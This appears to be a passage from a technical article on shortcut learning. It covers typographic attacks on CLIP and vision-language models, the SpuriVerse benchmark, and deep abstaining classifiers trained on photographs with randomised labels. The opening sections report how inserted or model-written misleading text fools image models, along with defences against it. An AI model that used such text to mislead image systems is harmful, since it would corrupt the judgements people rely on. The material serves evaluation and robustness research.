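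Across 99 encoders, the writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The researchers also tested models that answer in text. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Kind | Writing painted over | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | Encoder | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Encoder | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | Answers in text | 97.5% | 58.4% |
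| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | Answers in text | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Answers in text | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | Answers in text | 99.5% | 96.8% |

OpenAI's CLIP encoder chose the written word about twice as often as the object, whereas guessing would choose each half the time. Both LLaVA models use this encoder, yet the larger one was right 84.9% of the time, so the embedding must still have contained enough information about the object for a language model to use. Among the encoders, size made no clear difference, but training data did. The same ViT-B/16 design scored between 68.4% and 91.8% depending on its training set.

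On the same photographs, models tested in 2026 ranged from vulnerable to almost unaffected. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports scores for four models that answer in text: 78.7% for InternVL3.5-8B, 89.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 92.9% for LLaVA-OneVision-8B and 99.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. They scored far lower on another benchmark, where a model had written misleading text to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini scored 54.8% there and InternVL3.5-8B only 4.5%. A model that scores well on handwritten notes may therefore still be misled by text written to suit the picture.

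These are not the newest models of 2026. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) included GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, and found that inserted text could substantially reduce accuracy across the model families it tested. But the models were judging whether an image was real or generated, so the result does not show how well they would identify a labelled object. CLIP-type encoders remain vulnerable. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) tested five of them and reduced the confusion considerably without retraining, while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than 1%.

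Lu and colleagues also tested whether the look of the writing or its meaning caused the errors. On 600 pictures with misleading text, two models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised this to 64.6%. Replacing the words with neutral or meaningless ones, or removing them, raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for pictures without inserted text. The meaning of the text therefore mattered more than its look. A JPEG trace, by contrast, has no meaning and influences an encoder only through its association with certain subjects.

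Telling a model to inspect suspicious text before answering raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on the handwritten notes to 89.4% but lowered LLaVA-OneVision-8B's to 86.9%. Lu and colleagues' method makes two copies of a picture, replaces the suspect text in each with a different irrelevant word, and accepts the new answer only if both copies produce it. This raised the two models' accuracy to 95.6% and 98.7%. However, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only about 80% of its performance on questions that require reading, such as what a sign says, where the text is a core feature.

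### Misleading scenes in SpuriVerse

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* from a model's mistakes, whereas most benchmarks of spurious correlations start with a known one, such as the link between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images incorrectly. The researchers asked GPT-4o which of these errors could be due to a spurious correlation, then people checked the 1,717 candidates and kept 194.

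For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. For a question about the weather, all twenty pictures would be sunny, but only ten would include an umbrella. They kept a question if at least one of three models did 30 points worse with the feature present. This left 124 correlations, each with one original picture and ten synthetic ones. Most involve parts of the scene rather than artefacts, and some, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, are closer to ordinary visual confusion.

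All 15 models tested answer in text. The best score on the original pictures was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. These scores overstate the models' weakness, because the questions were chosen from GPT-4o's mistakes and the misleading feature points to a wrong option. The synthetic pictures are a fairer test. OpenAI's o3, which was not used to choose the questions, scored 50.0% on the synthetic pictures and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. This gap does not isolate the effect of the misleading feature, because the ordinary questions are about different pictures. A prompt that warned about spurious features raised GPT-4o's score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%.

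Yang and colleagues then trained two models further on some of the correlations and tested them on others. The table gives their accuracy on the original pictures for unseen correlations, and on ordinary questions.

| Further training on | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen correlations | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
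| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on some correlations clearly helped with others, though a fifth of 124 is only about 25 test pictures. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to consider the whole scene. But the most obvious answer was wrong in every misleading training picture, so the models may have learned to avoid obvious answers. That would also explain why they lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the retrained models on the matching pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish the two explanations.

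## Smudged photographs with random labels: the abstention experiment

Eye-screening programs learn to reject unreadable photographs because graders have already labelled many as unreadable. In 2019, Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether a network that could abstain would connect a smudge with bad labels without graders marking which photographs to reject. Some of their training photographs had a smudge and a random label, and nothing else in the data identified them as photographs to reject. Thulasidasan's doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning with Abstention* (2020), describes the experiment and gives the proofs behind its loss function.

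### The photographs and the network

The photographs came from STL-10, a benchmark of colour pictures, 96 pixels square, in ten classes: aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats, deer, dogs, horses, monkeys, ships and lorries. It has 5,000 labelled training photographs and 8,000 test photographs. The researchers added a smudge to 10% of the training photographs and gave those 500 random labels, so about 9% of the training set had wrong labels, as in the example with 100 smudges. They also smudged 10% of the test photographs, or 800, but kept their correct labels.

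The smudge stood for any feature that accompanies inconsistent labels in real data without the developer's knowledge. Thulasidasan writes that a classifier should abstain in that situation and leave the decision to someone else, possibly a human expert.

The researchers used VGG-16 for both the deep abstaining classifier (DAC) and the plain network. They trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, at epochs 60, 120 and 160. The DAC trained with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 20 epochs, because this made learning faster, and could abstain only after that.

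### A price for abstaining

With the abstention class, the DAC has eleven outputs, and their softmax probabilities add up to one. Let q be the probability of abstaining and p_i the probability of class i. The loss on one photograph is

L = (1 − q) H + α ln(1/(1 − q)), where H = −Σ t_i ln(p_i/(1 − q)).

As before, t_i marks the class named in the label. Dividing p_i by 1 − q gives the probability of class i given that the network does not abstain, so H is the usual cross-entropy over the ten real classes. The factor 1 − q reduces this loss as the abstention probability q rises.

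The second term is the penalty for abstaining, scaled by the setting α. It is zero when q is 0, 0.69α when q is 0.5 and 2.30α when q is 0.9, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. If α is very large, the network never abstains and the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If α is zero, the network can avoid all loss by abstaining on everything.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the network, when it answers a smudged photograph, gives each of the ten classes the same probability. H is then ln 10, or 2.30. Without abstention the loss is 2.30. With q at 0.5 it falls to 1.15 + 0.35 = 1.50, but with q at 0.95 it is back up to 1.61, because the penalty now outweighs the saving. The best value lies in between, and the slope of the loss shows where:

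dL/dq = −H + α/(1 − q).

The slope is zero at q = 1 − α/H, and this point is a minimum because the second derivative, α/(1 − q)², is always positive. If H is no larger than α, the slope is never negative and the loss is lowest at q = 0. The network should therefore abstain only when its cross-entropy on a photograph exceeds α, and abstain more strongly as the cross-entropy rises further. For the smudged photograph, the best q is 1 − 0.5/2.30, or about 0.78.

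The table shows the best abstention probability for three kinds of photograph. When the network answers, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on an easy photograph and 0.5 on a hard one.

| Penalty α | Clean and easy (H = 0.105) | Clean and hard (H = 0.69) | Smudged, random label (H = 2.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

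The network computes q from the pixels without seeing the label, so the relevant H is the average over all the labels that such photographs carry. The loss is linear in H, so the same formula applies to this average. For smudged photographs, the average can fall below 2.30 only if the network memorises individual labels.

A constant α did not work well. In a trial with 10% wrong labels, the DAC abstained on nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on α's value. The researchers therefore let α rise during training. The program keeps a running average of the loss during the first 20 epochs, sets α to 1/64 of that average when abstention begins, and raises α by a fixed amount after every epoch. If the average loss were 1 when abstention began, α would start at about 0.016, and the DAC would abstain with a probability above one half on any photograph whose label it gave a probability below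 about 97%. As α rises, abstaining remains worthwhile only on harder and harder photographs.

This loss is still in use. *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) applies the approach to networks that label regions of a medical image, and describes a 2025 successor that uses an estimate of the amount of label noise.

### Learning while abstaining

The DAC can still learn a training photograph's label when it abstains on that photograph. Thulasidasan proves that gradient descent never lowers the labelled class's score before the softmax. The researchers chose this property because a photograph with a high loss may be correctly labelled but difficult.

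Abstention does weaken the learning, however. When q has its best value, the pull on the label's class is 1 − q times the pull in a plain network with the same class probabilities. For the smudged photograph with α at 0.5, the pull is 0.22 × 0.9, or about 0.20, compared with 0.9 in the plain network. The random labels therefore have roughly a fifth of their usual influence on the class scores, but if training goes on for long enough, the DAC still memorises them and stops abstaining.

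The loss also favours a general link between smudges and abstention over separate decisions about 500 photographs. The abstention score, before the softmax, is a weighted sum of features that the network detects. Each photograph changes this score in proportion to

q[(1 − q)H − α],

upwards if the result is positive and downwards if it is negative. Suppose α is 0.5 and the DAC currently abstains with a probability of 0.2 on every photograph. A smudged photograph then pulls the score up by about 0.27, and an easy clean one pulls it down by about 0.08.

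A feature that detects the smudge is present only in the 500 smudged photographs, so the total pull on its weight is about +134. A feature that detects cats is present in about 50 smudged photographs and 450 clean ones, so the total pull on its weight is 50 × 0.27 − 450 × 0.083, or about −24. Training therefore makes the network more likely to abstain when it detects a smudge and less likely to when it detects a cat, although the training program has no record of which photographs are smudged.

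### What the DAC did

When abstention became possible at epoch 20, the DAC abstained on all but the easiest training photographs. It then abstained on fewer and fewer, with steep drops when the learning rate fell. Between epochs 120 and 150, the share it abstained on settled at about 10%, the same as the share of smudged photographs.

This agreement alone proves little, because the DAC could have abstained on a different tenth of the training set. The test photographs show that it had learned to abstain on smudged ones. At the best epoch, it abstained on most of the smudged test photographs (high recall), and almost all its abstentions were on smudged ones (high precision). Because the researchers had added the smudges themselves, to photographs that otherwise resembled the rest, the comparison is an insertion test like the one Adebayo and colleagues used, carried out on a whole test set.

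The best epoch was the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set with correct labels. A developer could copy the procedure without knowing about the smudge, but would need some reliable labels to decide when to stop. Thulasidasan acknowledges that a large enough set of such labels is often unavailable.

The researchers also made saliency maps from the network's last convolutional layer. On smudged photographs, the smudge dominated the map and the object hardly appeared. When they showed the DAC one of these photographs without its smudge, the object became much more prominent in the map and the DAC classified it correctly. Adebayo and colleagues found that a map can highlight a tag even when the network does not depend on it, so the changed answer is better evidence than the changed map. The maps cover only a few examples, but they agree with the counts on the test set.

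Abstaining did not give the DAC a clear advantage over the plain network. When the researchers plotted accuracy against coverage for both, varying coverage with a threshold on the highest softmax probability, the DAC's curve closely followed the plain network's. Thulasidasan does not find this surprising, because the two networks learn similarly from photographs on which the DAC does not abstain.

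The improvement came from a second round of training. The researchers removed the training photographs on which the DAC had abstained and trained a new plain network on the rest. This network was significantly more accurate than the plain network trained on everything, and its accuracy was also higher across the range of coverage. It also did better with selective guaranteed risk, a method that sets the threshold to keep the error rate below a limit chosen by the user. The DAC was therefore more useful for cleaning the training data than for classifying new photographs. The researchers later used it to find label errors in photographs that had no visible mark.

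### What the plain network may have learned

The plain network's test accuracy was over 82% when trained on uncorrupted data, but under 75% when trained on the set with smudges and random labels. At least two explanations could account for this drop.

| Effect of the random labels | Accuracy on clean test photographs | Accuracy on smudged test photographs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network fails only when a smudge is present | 82% | 10% | 74.8% |
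| The network becomes worse at recognising everything | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

The first row assumes that the network does no better than guessing on smudged photographs and is unaffected on the others, which gives 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 10 = 74.8, close to the reported figure. If this assumption is right, the plain network also learned to treat smudged photographs separately, but had no output for abstaining on them.

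This is an inference from the overall accuracy, and confirming it would require separate figures for smudged and clean photographs. It is plausible because cross-entropy rewards a network for lowering its confidence on photographs with random labels, as the calculation for the 100 smudged photographs showed. Also, when the researchers later blurred photographs instead of smudging them, they did test the plain network on the blurred ones, and it did no better than guessing.

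The accuracy curves suggest that the plain network has low confidence when it detects a smudge, giving every class a similar probability. Accuracy at the level of guessing does not establish this, because the network could also have memorised the random labels and given confident but arbitrary answers to new smudged photographs. If it had done so for hundreds of photographs, discarding its least confident answers would not have removed these errors, and its curve should have fallen clearly below the DAC's.

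The choice of explanation also affects how to interpret the gain from retraining. The new network had seen few or no smudges in training, which gave it little basis for treating a smudged cat differently from any other cat. If it was right on 75% of the smudged test photographs and still on 82% of the clean ones, its overall accuracy would be 81.3%, a gain of 6.5 points without any improvement on clean photographs. If the gain came only from the smudged photographs, the bad labels had done almost no harm to the classification of unmarked images. Under the second explanation, the gain would instead come from better recognition in general.

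### Unreliable, or just an eleventh class?

Thulasidasan writes that the DAC appears to have learned a clear association between the smudge and unreliable training data, and that the smudge has become "a separate class all unto itself". The experiment supports the second, weaker claim much better than the first.

An ordinary network trained with the 500 photographs labelled "smudged", as an eleventh class, would also pick out smudged test photographs with high recall and precision. Its saliency maps would presumably highlight the smudge, and it would recognise the object once the smudge was gone. But it would have learned nothing about the reliability of labels, so these results cannot show that the DAC learned more than how to detect smudges.

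Nobody labelled the smudged photographs as cases for the DAC to abstain on. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, describe the abstention class as an extra class with no training data. The DAC began to use that class for smudged photographs because it could not predict their random labels. With correct labels on the same photographs, H could fall below α, and the loss would not favour abstaining. The random labels therefore caused the DAC to link the smudge with the abstention class.

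This reply is right about how the DAC acquired its rule, but the objection concerns the rule itself. After training, the DAC maps pixels to eleven outputs by a fixed calculation. It would abstain on a smudged photograph from a new source even if all of that source's labels were correct, just as the network with the "smudged" class would still report a smudge. The word "unreliable" explains why the researchers expected the abstention class to respond to smudges, but it does not describe anything beyond the smudge that the DAC detects in a new photograph.

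Even during training, abstention depends on how hard a label is to predict, whatever the reason. A clean photograph that could equally well show either of two classes has an H of 0.69, and with α at 0.5 the best abstention probability is already 0.28. Dhaubhadel and colleagues later used a DAC to classify 1.04 million cancer pathology reports, which are texts rather than images. To reach 97% accuracy on the type of tumour, the DAC abstained on 78.5% of the reports. When the researchers examined lung and breast cancers, they traced the errors to label noise, insufficient information, conflicting evidence and overlapping classes, such as a general type of cancer and one of its subtypes. The user cannot tell from an abstention alone which of these caused it.

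*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024), a philosophical study of systems that abstain, distinguishes abstention on outliers from abstention on ambiguous cases. The smudged photographs were ambiguous, but only because the researchers had randomised their labels; the objects in them remained recognisable. They were not outliers, since a tenth of the training set looked like them.

Three more experiments would narrow the possibilities. The simplest is to train a DAC on the same smudges with correct labels, to rule out that it abstains only because the smudges hide the objects. Another is to use several marks with different amounts of label noise. With α at 0.5, the formula gives an abstention probability of about 0.78 for a mark whose labels are all random, 0.70 for one with half of them random, and almost zero for one with a tenth random. If the DAC's abstention rates followed this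 order, it would have learned something about how predictable the labels were for each mark. The third is to test the DAC on photographs with a scratch or a fingerprint that never appeared in training. If it abstained more often on these, that would suggest it had learned something about damaged photographs in general.

Thulasidasan comes closest to the first of these tests in a later chapter on recognising objects from unknown classes, where he considers adding a smudge to every photograph of an unknown object and to some photographs of known ones. In his examples, the network still responded strongly to a smudged horse or car, but for unknown objects it responded mainly to the smudge and abstained. So a network that has also seen the smudge on well-labelled photographs need not abstain whenever the smudge appears. But he trained this network with ordinary cross-entropy and explicit abstention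 labels for the unknown objects, so it did not have to learn from contradictory labels when to abstain. The share of known objects to smudge also needed careful adjustment for each dataset, and he left the idea out of his main tests.

Another weakness of the DAC's rule is that it refuses photographs a person could easily classify. If the labels on smudged training photographs are worthless, it makes sense to ignore them and classify a smudged photograph of a cat using what the clean photographs show about cats. Schuster compares abstention in machines with suspended judgement in people. A person who suspends judgement about an animal in a photograph normally lacks the evidence to identify it, whereas the DAC abstains when the evidence is visible, because labels on other photographs with the same mark were wrong.

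In this sense the flag is a shortcut too. It works as long as smudges and bad labels occur together, and fails when a smudge appears on a photograph that the network could have classified correctly. The retrained network's higher accuracy suggests that the smudged test photographs were of this kind. Abstaining on them counts as a success in the experiment, but a clinic would count it as lost coverage, like the rejected eye photographs in Thailand.

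Abstaining can still be the right policy if the cause of the errors in the training labels also affects new cases. If annotators mislabelled a certain type of scan because the disease is hard to see on it, there is little reason to trust the network's answers on new scans of that type. The smudge experiment cannot show whether a DAC would distinguish such scans from images with a harmless mark, because the researchers assigned the labels at random and the smudge did not cause the errors.

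The smudge was also unusually easy to learn because it looked much the same in every photograph. Thulasidasan concedes that this may have made the task easier than a realistic one. For a harder version, the researchers left out the smudge and randomised the label of every monkey image in the training set.

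## Monkeys, blurred images and longer training: how robust the result is

The training set's 500 monkey photographs include chimpanzees, macaques and baboons, so they vary far more than the smudge did. In another variant, Thulasidasan blurred the whole picture instead of adding the smudge. The DAC learned to abstain on both the monkeys and the blurred images, but if training continues for long enough, it stops abstaining altogether.

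### Monkeys with random labels

The DAC abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set and on far fewer images of other classes. When it abstained on a monkey, the saliency map highlighted the animal itself.

The plain network classified about 20% of the monkeys correctly and spread its other answers over all the classes. Many of its answers had a probability of 0.9 or more, and most of these were wrong, so a threshold on the highest softmax probability would not catch them. The accuracy curves suggest that smudged photographs had not caused this problem. With monkeys, the DAC was slightly but consistently more accurate than the plain network at the same coverage. The researchers did not repeat the second round of training, because removing the photographs on which the DAC abstained would have removed a whole class.

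Thulasidasan does not find the 20% surprising, because about a tenth of the monkeys had received the right label by chance. But that alone would suggest an accuracy of about 10%. The rest may have to do with the label "monkey" appearing only on monkeys, while "cat" appeared on 500 cats and about 50 monkeys. A person could work out from this what the unnamed animals are called. That inference would not lower the cross-entropy loss, however, because every label was equally likely on a photograph of a monkey.

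The experiment answers the objection that the DAC can only detect simple, uniform features. But a monkey is not an artefact, and the noise here is what the survey by Song and colleagues calls class-dependent, since every monkey was equally likely to be mislabelled. Thulasidasan's own explanation also supports the view that the abstention class is just an eleventh class. He says the DAC learned what monkeys look like much as an ordinary network would from correct labels, but associated them with abstention instead of the label "monkey".

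Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for classification problems*, tried something similar with ten classes of artificial sea-surface temperature maps. They gave every map in two of the classes a random wrong label, and trained networks with an abstention class but a different loss function. At most levels of coverage, these networks were more accurate than plain networks after their least confident answers were discarded.

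### Blurred photographs

For the other variant, the researchers blurred 20% of the training and test photographs, across all classes, and gave the blurred training photographs random labels. Blur leaves no mark in any particular place, so the DAC had to link abstention to missing fine detail. It abstained on most of the blurred test photographs and was right on about 79% of those it classified. The plain network was right on 63% of all test photographs and on about 9.8% of the blurred ones, a rate no better than guessing.

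These two figures are enough to calculate the plain network's accuracy on sharp photographs, x:

0.8x + 0.2 × 9.8 = 63, so x ≈ 76.3%.

The smudge experiment did not show whether random labels harm a plain network only when the mark is present or make it worse at recognising everything. Here, most of the harm was on the blurred photographs. A plain network trained on uncorrupted data scored about 82%, so the total loss was 19 points. The blurred photographs account for 0.2 × (82 − 9.8), or about 14.4 points, and the sharp ones for the remaining 4.6. The loss on sharp photographs may come from having only 4,000 useful labels instead of 5,000, rather than from the wrong labels themselves. Training a plain network on the 4,000 sharp photographs alone would show how much of the loss this explains.

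The DAC's 79% is higher than the plain network's 76.3%, but this doesn't prove that it was better at recognising sharp photographs, because it could abstain on some of them. If the DAC classified sharp photographs no better than the plain network but abstained on 3.4% of them, all of which it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest would also be 79%.

Blur is subtler than a smudge, but the researchers used one kind of blur throughout, so neither variant tests artefacts that vary between images, such as smudges of many shapes and sizes.

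### Why the abstentions stop

In the smudge experiment, the DAC's abstention rate held steady at about 10% for a time. After the learning rate fell again at epoch 160, the DAC began to memorise the random labels, abstained less and less, and became less accurate on new photographs.

Abstaining is worthwhile only while H, the cross-entropy over the real classes, exceeds the penalty α. H falls as the network memorises a photograph's label, even though memorising the label doesn't make it more reliable. If α is 0.5, answering becomes better than abstaining once the network gives the label a probability above e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

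The rising penalty makes this happen sooner. When α reaches 1, the network only has to give the label a probability of 37% before abstaining stops being worthwhile. Thulasidasan suggests that the cuts in the learning rate matter because smaller steps let training settle into a narrow minimum of the loss, where the network's decision boundary is complicated enough to fit the random labels. This agrees with earlier findings that networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual labels. He also links the steep drops in abstention at epochs 60 and 120 to memorisation. Those drops probably had another cause as well, because the DAC was still abstaining on many clean photographs and could stop by learning to classify them.

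The same thing happened without a visible mark. When Thulasidasan randomised different proportions of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, abstention eventually fell to zero. In *Generalizing Abstention for Noise-Robust Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, another research group trained a DAC to label regions of cataract surgery images, with 15% label noise. Abstention rose sharply once the network was allowed to abstain, then quickly fell to almost zero.

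### Keeping the penalty constant

Keeping α constant does not solve the problem. Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that as the number of epochs grows without limit, a DAC with a constant α ends up abstaining on everything or on nothing.

The proof has two cases. If α is close to zero, the penalty for abstaining is almost zero and the abstention probability q rises towards 1. The gradients for the real classes then shrink towards zero, so the network stops learning and keeps abstaining.

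In the other case, the network continues to learn its labels. Training raises the abstention score only while α is below the threshold

τ = (1 − q)H.

Let p be the probability of the labelled class and a its score before the softmax. With the other scores held fixed, the threshold changes with a at the rate

dτ/da = −(1 − p − q) + qp ln((1 − q)/p).

Since ln(1 + x) is never greater than x, the last term is at most q(1 − p − q). The whole expression is then at most −(1 − q)(1 − p − q), which is never positive. Gradient descent keeps raising the score of the labelled class, so τ keeps falling. Once τ is below α, training lowers the abstention score until the DAC stops abstaining.

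However, a threshold can keep falling without ever dropping below α. The argument assumes that training can keep raising the score of every photograph's own label, which is possible only if the network can memorise random labels. A network that could not tell the smudged photographs apart could not raise the score of one random label without lowering others. H would then stay at 2.30 on average, and with α at 0.5 the best abstention probability would remain 0.78.

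A small experiment supports this reading. Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*, trained a network to predict one number from another. In 30% of the examples the two numbers lay close to a straight line, and in the other 70% they had no clear pattern. The network had only two hidden layers of five units, enough to learn the line but not to fit the other examples. With α fixed at 0.1, its abstention rate stopped changing by the second epoch in which it could abstain. The experiment used a different loss and very simple data, so it does not contradict the lemma for a large image network, but it suggests that the all-or-nothing outcome depends on memorisation.

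Thulasidasan tried 20 constant penalties, with α from 0.014 to 3.02, and abstention moved towards 0% or 100%. The extreme values were bound to fail. At 0.014, abstaining is worthwhile whenever the network gives the label a probability below 98.6%, while at 3.02, with ten classes, it is not worthwhile even when the network is guessing. The intermediate values are better evidence for the lemma because they could in principle have separated unreliable labels from good ones.

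### Adjusting the penalty by feedback

In his thesis, Thulasidasan keeps the DAC abstaining by adjusting α after every batch with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. These controllers are standard in industry and correct a process based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

Let r* be the abstention rate the developer wants and r_t the rate measured at batch t. The measured rate is a moving average, because the share of abstentions in a single batch varies a lot by chance. The error is e_t = r* − r_t. With the settings that Thulasidasan used, and counting each batch as one unit of time, the update is

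u_t = 0.1 e_t + 0.1 (e_1 + … + e_t) + 0.05 (e_t − e_(t−1)),

α_t = max(0, α_(t−1) − u_t).

Suppose the target abstention rate is 10% and the measured rate has fallen from 7% to 6%. The error is 0.04, up from 0.03. If the accumulated error is 0.10, then u_t is 0.004 + 0.010 + 0.0005 = 0.0145, and an α of 0.5 falls to 0.4855. This slightly lowers the penalty for abstaining, so the rate should rise again. If the DAC abstained too often, the correction would raise α.

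Thulasidasan repeated the smudge, monkey and blur experiments with this controller. The abstention rate reached its target after about 60 epochs and remained stable for the rest of the 200. Precision and recall were very high on smudged and blurred photographs. They were lower on monkeys, but no worse than at the best epoch without the controller.

A steady abstention rate would not by itself show that the result is robust, because the controller determines only how many images the DAC abstains on. If the network had memorised the random labels as thoroughly as the correct ones, the controller would still have kept the rate at 10%, but the DAC could have abstained on any images. The high precision and recall show that this did not happen. Abstaining on a photograph also weakens the training pressure to fit its label, so continued abstention probably slowed memorisation.

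The thesis gives the target as 10% in all three experiments, although the earlier blur experiment blurred 20% of the photographs. If the DAC had abstained on half as many images as were blurred, its recall could not have been much above 50%. The high recall therefore suggests that the target and the share of blurred photographs were the same.

The DAC was less precise on images with randomly scattered wrong labels and no mark. When 60% of the labels were wrong, about 80% of its abstentions were on mislabelled images. If it abstains on 60 of every 100 images at that precision, it removes 48 of the 60 wrong labels. The other 12 are among the 40 remaining images, so about 30% of those images are still mislabelled.

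Barnes and Barnes used the same kind of controller for targets between 5% and 95%. It was unstable at high targets when they measured the rate batch by batch, because a 90% target leaves only about three examples to answer in a batch of 32. They therefore updated α from the combined rate over six batches.

Other methods put the expected noise rate into the loss function. The informed deep abstaining classifier (IDAC) replaces the DAC's penalty with α(η − r)², where η is the expected noise rate and r is the share of the batch on which the classifier abstains. The study of surgical images compared the IDAC with the DAC and with ordinary cross-entropy. The scores in the table measure the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over the classes.

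| Label noise in the cataract images | Ordinary training | DAC | IDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.0 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| 15% | 64.2 | 65.9 | 64.9 |
| 25% | 52.3 | 60.6 | 58.2 |

At 15% noise, IDAC continued to abstain after the DAC had almost stopped, yet the DAC had the higher score. Across two image collections, each tested at six noise levels, the DAC scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. A DAC that abstains only early in training can therefore still learn more from noisy data than an ordinary network does. But a developer who wants it to reject marked images after training needs the abstentions to last.

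### Estimating the noise rate or choosing when to stop

The controller needs a target, which Thulasidasan sets to the noise rate. He recommends estimating the rate by checking a random sample of labels by hand. To estimate a proportion p to within ε with 95% confidence, the sample size n must satisfy

n ≥ (1.96/ε)² p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so 0.96/ε² labels are always enough. For a margin of five percentage points this is 384, or about 380 in the thesis, even if the training set contains millions of images. (The thesis omits the square on ε in its final formula, but its figure of 380 requires it.)

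Even a small error in the estimate affects the result. If the true rate is 10%, a sample of 380 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A target of 7% would limit recall to about 70% of the marked images, and a target of 13% would limit precision to about 77%.

The noise rate can also be the wrong target. For the network to abstain on every marked image, the controller must be set to the share of images with the mark, which equals the noise rate only if every label on those images is wrong. The difference was small in the smudge experiment, where 10% of the photographs had a smudge and 9% had a wrong label. In another of Barnes and Barnes's tests, 71% of the maps belonged to a recognisable unreliable group, but only half of that group had wrong labels, so the noise rate was 35%. With the controller set to that rate, the network would have answered on half of the unreliable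 maps.

Checking labels by hand may also make the controller unnecessary. A person who checked 380 photographs from the smudged training set would find about 34 wrong labels, all on smudged photographs, and would probably notice the connection. The controller is more useful when the mark is hard to see, as with traces of compression.

Without a controller, the developer has to stop training before the DAC memorises the random labels. The researchers did this by choosing the epoch with the best validation accuracy. This method needs no estimate of the noise rate and directly measures how well the network classifies new images, but Thulasidasan argues that estimating the noise rate is often less work than collecting enough reliable validation labels. With 380 validation labels, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about four points. Comparisons between epochs are more precise than this,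 because every epoch is tested on the same images, but with so few labels the developer could still choose a poor epoch. The same 380 hand-checked labels could be used both to estimate the noise rate and to measure validation accuracy, since the person checking them can correct the wrong ones.

The results without the controller may also be somewhat too favourable. In the blur experiment, the thesis attributes the same results to the "test set" in one place and to the "validation" images in another. The researchers may therefore have chosen the best epoch using the same photographs on which they measured precision and recall. This would matter less for the controller experiments, because abstention stayed accurate over many epochs.

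Barnes and Barnes combined the two methods. They considered only epochs whose abstention rate was within ten percentage points of the target, and chose the one with the highest validation accuracy. Their validation data apparently contained wrong labels too, since they removed mislabelled examples from both the training and validation sets for a comparison with ideal data. Random errors lower the measured accuracy of every network, but they don't necessarily change which epoch looks best, so an uncleaned validation set may still be useful.

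For their classifier of cancer reports, Dhaubhadel and colleagues set a target for accuracy instead of abstention. Their program adjusts α during training to keep accuracy within a chosen range while abstaining as little as possible. This avoids having to estimate the noise rate, but it requires labels good enough to measure accuracy. They also note that the same α can produce different abstention rates on different parts of the data, so a penalty that suits one collection of reports may not suit another.

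## From artificial marks to real annotation errors

In the smudge, blur and monkey experiments, a visible feature marked the photographs with random labels. Real annotation errors may have no such sign, or one that nobody has noticed. Abstention training can still limit the damage from these errors, but researchers have rarely shown that a network learned to recognise the unreliable examples.

### Removing wrong labels that have no mark

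Thulasidasan and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10, regardless of what the photographs showed, and used the DAC to clean the training set. They took the network from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, ignored its abstention output, and removed every photograph whose training label differed from the network's choice among the ten classes. They then trained a new plain network on the rest.

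The table gives the results for ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. "Perfect cleaning" means removing exactly the photographs with wrong labels.

| Labels randomised | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy after cleaning | Accuracy after perfect cleaning | Photographs the DAC removed | Wrong labels among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 92.6% | 24% | 1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 41% | 3% |
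| 60% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 56% | 7% |
| 80% | 67.2% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 75% | 16% |

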